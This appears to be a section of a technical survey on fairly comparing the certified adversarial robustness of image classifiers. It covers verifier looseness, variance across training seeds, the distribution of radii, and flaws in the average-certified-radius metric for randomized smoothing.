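| Model | Radii | Mean | Median | Certified accuracy at 0.05 | Certified accuracy at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.20, 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 40% | 40% |
| B | 0, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 80% | 0% |

Model A has the larger mean radius, but B has twice the certified accuracy at radius 0.05. At 0.1, A has the higher certified accuracy. Leaving out the misclassified input would raise B's mean radius to 0.075 and its certified accuracy at 0.05 to 100%.

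The mean radius equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε. For model A, certified accuracy is 100% up to 0.01, 80% up to 0.02, 60% up to 0.03, 40% up to 0.20 and 20% up to 0.24. Multiplying each share by the width of its interval and adding the results gives 0.10. About three quarters of that area lies beyond 0.03, where at most two inputs are still certified. A few inputs with very large radii can therefore raise the mean considerably, even if nobody expects perturbations of that size.

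The ranking of real networks by robustness can also reverse as the radius grows. Bosman and colleagues compared two MNIST networks, testing each on training images it classified correctly. At a radius of 0.012, the first was robust on 100% of its images and the second on 93%. At 0.04, the shares were 49% and 66%.

### Fast-Lin's comparison of defences

Weng and colleagues used their two fast verifiers, Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip, to compare two defences on MNIST. One was adversarial training with perturbations up to 0.3. The other was defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened class probabilities that an earlier network produces. The average certified ℓ∞ radii against a randomly chosen wrong class were:

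| Network and verifier | No defence | Distillation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, Fast-Lin | 0.0221 | 0.0383 | 0.1728 |
| 3 layers, Fast-Lip | 0.0122 | 0.0249 | 0.1162 |
| 4 layers, Fast-Lin | 0.0082 | 0.0205 | 0.1121 |
| 4 layers, Fast-Lip | 0.00145 | 0.0078 | 0.0505 |

The defences rank in the same order under both verifiers, and Weng and colleagues conclude that the larger radii confirm the value of adversarial training. But the size of the improvement depends on the verifier. On the four-layer network, adversarial training multiplied the certified radius by 14 with Fast-Lin and by 35 with Fast-Lip. The average exact radius grew by a single factor, so at least one verifier's bounds must have become tighter or looser relative to it.

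The comparison doesn't include attack radii for the defended networks, but Weng and colleagues measured them for undefended networks of the same sizes, with averages of 0.148 for three layers and 0.130 for four. These figures allow a test that works however loose the verifier is, because a model whose certified radius exceeds another's attack radius must also have the larger exact radius.

The three-layer network with adversarial training passes this test, since 0.173 is more than 0.148. If the averages cover comparable images, adversarial training moved the decision boundary farther away. With four layers, 0.112 is less than 0.130, so the radii alone don't prove an improvement.

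The evidence for distillation is much weaker. Distillation raised the Fast-Lin radius by a factor of 1.7 for the three-layer network and 2.5 for the four-layer one. Looseness in the bound alone can produce a difference that large. Without a defence, the three-layer network has 2.7 times the certified radius of the four-layer one, although their attack radii differ by only 14%. Weng and colleagues also note that stronger attacks had already defeated many proposed defences.

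### When the verifier favours one model

A network trained to do well on one verifier's bound can look less robust under another verifier. Wong and Kolter's increase from 0.007 to about 0.1, for example, came partly from a tighter bound. Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, isolated the effect with two MNIST networks of the same size. One had training based on a semidefinite relaxation, and the other had Wong and Kolter's training, which uses a linear relaxation. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 the results were:

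| Test | Semidefinite training | Linear training |
|---|---|---|
| Certified by the linear verifier | 42% | 82% |
| Certified by a semidefinite verifier | 88% | 88% |
| Not broken by the attack | 90% | 88% |

The linear verifier makes the second network look almost twice as robust as the first. The other two rows show that the true share of robust inputs is between 88% and 90% for the first network and 88% for the second. Using the same verifier for both models therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Attack results would have revealed the problem even without the semidefinite verifier, because 48% of inputs for the first network are neither certified by the linear verifier nor broken by the attack, compared with only 6% for the second.

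Maleki and colleagues recommend combining verifiers, since a proof from any one of them is enough. Their program tries the linear verifier first and runs the semidefinite one only on inputs the linear one fails to certify. This cut the average time per input from 329 minutes to 191 for the first network and 59 for the second. In another of their examples, the two verifiers certified 14% and 22% of inputs separately but 36% together, because the semidefinite solver failed to converge on some inputs. A search for radii can likewise keep the largest radius that any verifier has proved.

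Two networks that tie at one radius may not tie at others. At a radius of 0.25, a faster version of the combined method certified 36% of inputs for the first network and 78% for the second. Those percentages alone don't show how much of the difference comes from the networks.

A complete verifier removes looseness if every query finishes. With a time limit, networks that are easier to verify still have an advantage. Bosman and colleagues used a complete verifier on three versions of a small convolutional MNIST network. Adding their average verification gap to the average certified radius gives the average size at which the search found a counterexample:

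| Training | Average certified radius | Average counterexample radius |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.138 | 0.150 |
| DiffAI, which trains on a relaxation | 0.149 | 0.155 |
| Adversarial | 0.159 | 0.196 |

DiffAI raised the certified radius by 0.011 but the counterexample radius by only 0.005, so more than half of the apparent gain could come from easier proofs. The search took 0.8 hours per image on the DiffAI network and 2.7 hours on the ordinary one. The ranges for these two networks overlap, so they don't settle which network is more robust. The adversarially trained network's certified average is above the ordinary network's counterexample average, which supports a real improvement, although the averages cover slightly different sets of images.

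### The distribution of radii

Looseness is much less of a problem for the 12 ordinary, fully connected MNIST networks that Bosman and colleagues studied with parallel binary search. Missing answers widened few of the brackets, so the certified radii are close to the exact ones, and their distribution mostly reflects the networks themselves.

For 11 of the 12 networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve, so most radii are fairly small and a few are much larger. One network had a mean radius of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038. A log-normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation has a median of 0.064 and puts about 83% of images at or above 0.04. If the fit is good, a modest sample could therefore be enough to predict certified accuracy at many radii.

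The evidence for the fit is limited. Bosman and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves. With about 100 images per network, the test may miss moderate departures from a log-normal shape. With 400 images on five of the networks, the test rejected the log-normal distribution, although the curves looked much like the earlier ones. They attribute this to the test's behaviour on large samples of discrete data. The radii lie on a grid with steps of 0.002, which could cause a rejection by itself, but a larger sample also makes real departures easier to detect. The log-normal curve is best treated as an approximation, especially for the smallest radii, which have few observations.

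Bosman and colleagues say their finding contradicts a 2023 paper on input validation by J. Liu and colleagues, who reported that the radii of some networks seemed to follow a normal distribution. The two results may be compatible. J. Liu and colleagues studied different MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and used an incomplete verifier, whose looseness can change the shape of the distribution. A normal distribution can't fit the radii exactly, because it allows negative values, but it resembles a log-normal distribution when the spread is small compared with the mean.

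Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between the radii of training and test images for any network. They suggest training images may be enough to assess a network's robustness. Yet the mean radius was lower on test images for 10 of the 12 networks and the same for the other two. All the networks used nearly the same images, so the test images may have been harder. A small drop on unseen images is also possible, and a separate significance test on each network could easily miss it.

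The same image can have a large radius on one network and a small one on another. Bosman and colleagues compared how networks order images by radius using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two networks put the images in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Across pairs of networks, the correlation averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, and ranged from 0.13 to 0.82. It tended to be higher between networks with similar architectures.

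This correlation is a reason to compare models on the same images. With a standard deviation of 0.038 and a separate set of 100 images for each model, the difference between two mean radii has a standard error of about 0.0054. Using the same 100 images for both models, with a correlation of 0.39, reduces the standard error to about 0.0042. Even then, a difference of 0.005 could easily be due to chance.

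Adversarial training greatly increased the radii. For one fully connected MNIST network, the mean radius over correctly classified test images was 0.068 with ordinary training, 0.223 with training on a single-step attack, and 0.290 with training on a multi-step attack. If misclassified images count as zero, both adversarially trained versions have a mean of 0.223, because the multi-step version classified only 77 of the 100 test images correctly, while the single-step version classified all 100.

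The distributions also changed shape. For the adversarially trained versions of two fully connected MNIST networks, the test rejected the log-normal distribution in seven of eight cases. The reverse happened on one traffic-sign network, where the radii fit a log-normal distribution only after adversarial training. A mean and standard deviation therefore can't replace the full distribution when comparing models that were trained differently.

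### Variation between random seeds

Most comparisons use one trained network per method. Training starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, so repeating it with another random seed gives a different network. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much the seed matters. They trained ten small residual networks on MNIST with different seeds, stopping each at 99.4% accuracy. They trained ten more to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars, stopping at 84%. They then ran the complete verifier α,β-CROWN on each network with the same 100 images, allowing five minutes per query.

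| Dataset | Radius | Mean share certified | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The MNIST networks' ordinary accuracy varied by only 0.057 points. Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on improving certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. The largest improvement in these papers was 9.85 points, less than the highest standard deviation on either dataset. Le and Cao conclude that many published gains are unconvincing.

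The variation looks less extreme when measured in radii. Between ε = 0.006 and ε = 0.008, the mean share certified on MNIST falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 increase in ε. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a shift of roughly 0.001 in the radii, or about a seventh of the tested radius. When many inputs have radii close to the tested ε, this small shift produces a large difference in certified accuracy.

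The result may not apply to the papers in the survey either. Le and Cao's networks had ordinary training, which does nothing to control the certified radius, whereas the surveyed methods aim to improve it. Some of the variation may also come from how easily each network can be verified within five minutes. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) trained smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers with three seeds and found standard deviations of at most 0.44 points in certified accuracy. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the variation, but that estimate is far below Le and Cao's.

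The number of seeds a comparison needs depends on this variation. With a standard deviation of six points, typical of the Mars results, it takes about 12 networks per method for a five-point difference between two training methods to equal two standard errors. With a standard deviation of 0.4 points, one network per method would be enough to detect the same difference.

Choosing the best seed is another option if the aim is to deploy one network. Le and Cao warn that a seed that does best by luck may not do best on new data. They split their 100 images in half and correlated the networks' results on the two halves. The correlation was at least 0.97 on MNIST but as low as 0.31 on Mars images. With only 50 images in each half, however, chance can move a network's share by about seven percentage points, which is more than the networks usually differed by on the Mars images. The low correlation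 may therefore mean the test was too small. Choosing a seed on one set of images and reporting its radii on another would avoid overstating its robustness.

### Average certified radius for smoothed classifiers

Papers on randomized smoothing often report the average certified radius, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using it. Their first objection concerns a classifier that always returns the same class, so that only the number of samples limits its radius. With K equally common classes, it is correct on 1/K of the inputs, and its average certified radius is

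(σ / K) · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N))

where σ is the noise level, N the number of noisy copies and α the allowed probability of error. This average grows without limit as N increases.

But the constant classifier's average radius grows very slowly with the number of copies. With ten classes, σ = 1, α = 0.001 and the usual 100,000 copies, it is 0.38. The best classifier in Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments averages 0.844, and the constant classifier would need more than 10¹⁷ copies per image to match that.

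The problem is more serious with two classes. Sun and colleagues compare the constant classifier with one that gives the correct class for 90% of the noisy copies of every input:

| Noisy copies | Constant classifier | 90% correct on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The order of the two classifiers changes twice as the number of copies grows. With 100,000 copies, the constant classifier reaches about 1.9, even though it is wrong on half the inputs. The other classifier is right on every input but can't exceed 1.28.

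The cause is the Gaussian formula, r = σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the probability of the correct class under noise. Near p = 0.5, raising p by 0.01 adds about 0.025σ to the radius. Near p = 0.99, the radius grows 15 times as fast. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.76σ, slightly more than raising it from 0 to 0.76. A training method can therefore raise the average radius most by raising p on inputs that are already easy.

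Sun and colleagues tested this by designing a training method that deliberately neglects hard images. It discards images with a low p partway through training, samples easy images more often, and looks for noise that still fools the network on them. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, it discarded 20% of the training images and still achieved the highest average. The table compares it with plain training on noisy images and with CAT-RS, the best of the earlier methods by this measure:

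| Training | Average certified radius | Accuracy at 0 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Neglecting hard images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The higher averages come with lower ordinary accuracy, which the average does not show. Sun and colleagues also reviewed ten papers that adapted their models and claimed the best results so far. Seven based the claim on the average alone, without an improvement at every radius.

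The main answer to this criticism is that the gains at larger radii are real guarantees. At a radius of 1.5, the method that neglects hard images certifies three times as many images as plain training on noise. Sun and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the field has made progress. Their results are evidence against ranking models by one number, but they don't settle which model is better for a particular use. A user concerned about perturbations up to 1.5 has reason to choose the third model, and one concerned mainly about ordinary accuracy has reason to choose the first.

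When all models use the same number of samples and the same α, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at a range of radii, using the best noise level for each. When those settings vary, they recommend estimating p with many samples and reporting its distribution, so other researchers can calculate results for their own settings. For the third method with σ = 1, a radius of 0.5 requires p to be about 0.81 if the program draws 100 copies and allows a 1% error. About 31.6% of images reach that value, whereas the method certified 36.5% using 100,000 copies.

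At a fixed noise level, p determines the radius, so the distribution of p contains the same information as the sorted curve of radii. One model is clearly better only if, for every threshold from 0.5 upwards, a larger share of its images has p at or above that threshold. In many pairs, neither model meets this condition, including the pair of plain noise training and the method that neglects hard images.

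### Requirements for a fair comparison

A comparison of radii needs attack results beside the certified ones, and more than one seed if it concerns training methods. The searches also have to use the same settings:

- **Inputs.** Every model needs the same images, with misclassified ones counted as zero or reported separately. The rival classes must match too. On Weng and colleagues' undefended three-layer network, the average Fast-Lin radius was 0.0183 against the runner-up class and 0.0243 against the least likely one.
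- **Norm and scale.** Radii must use the same norm and the same units. Many programs divide MNIST pixels by their standard deviation, about 0.31, which turns a radius of 0.1 into 0.32. Le and Cao normalise their images but give their radii without a scale, so their 0.007 may not be comparable with anyone else's.
- **Search range.** A cap on the radius lowers the mean of the more robust model. Bosman and colleagues searched only up to 0.399 on MNIST, which could matter for networks with a mean of 0.290. For smoothed classifiers, the number of samples sets the cap, so it must be the same for every model, as must α and the radius formula. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* shows that the version using the runner-up's probability never gives a smaller radius than the simpler one when both use the same true probabilities.
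- **Tolerance.** The final bracket has to be much narrower than the difference between the models. Bosman and colleagues used steps of 1/255, or 0.0039, on CIFAR-10. One ordinary network had a mean radius of 0.002, about half a step, so many of its images must have received a radius of zero.
- **Time-outs.** All models need the same time limit, hardware and memory. The results should include both ends of each bracket. Dropping images without any answer can bias the comparison towards those that are easy to verify. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, 62% of the test images had no answer at any radius. Counting the lower end as zero and the upper end as unknown keeps such images in the comparison without treating a time-out as evidence of weakness.
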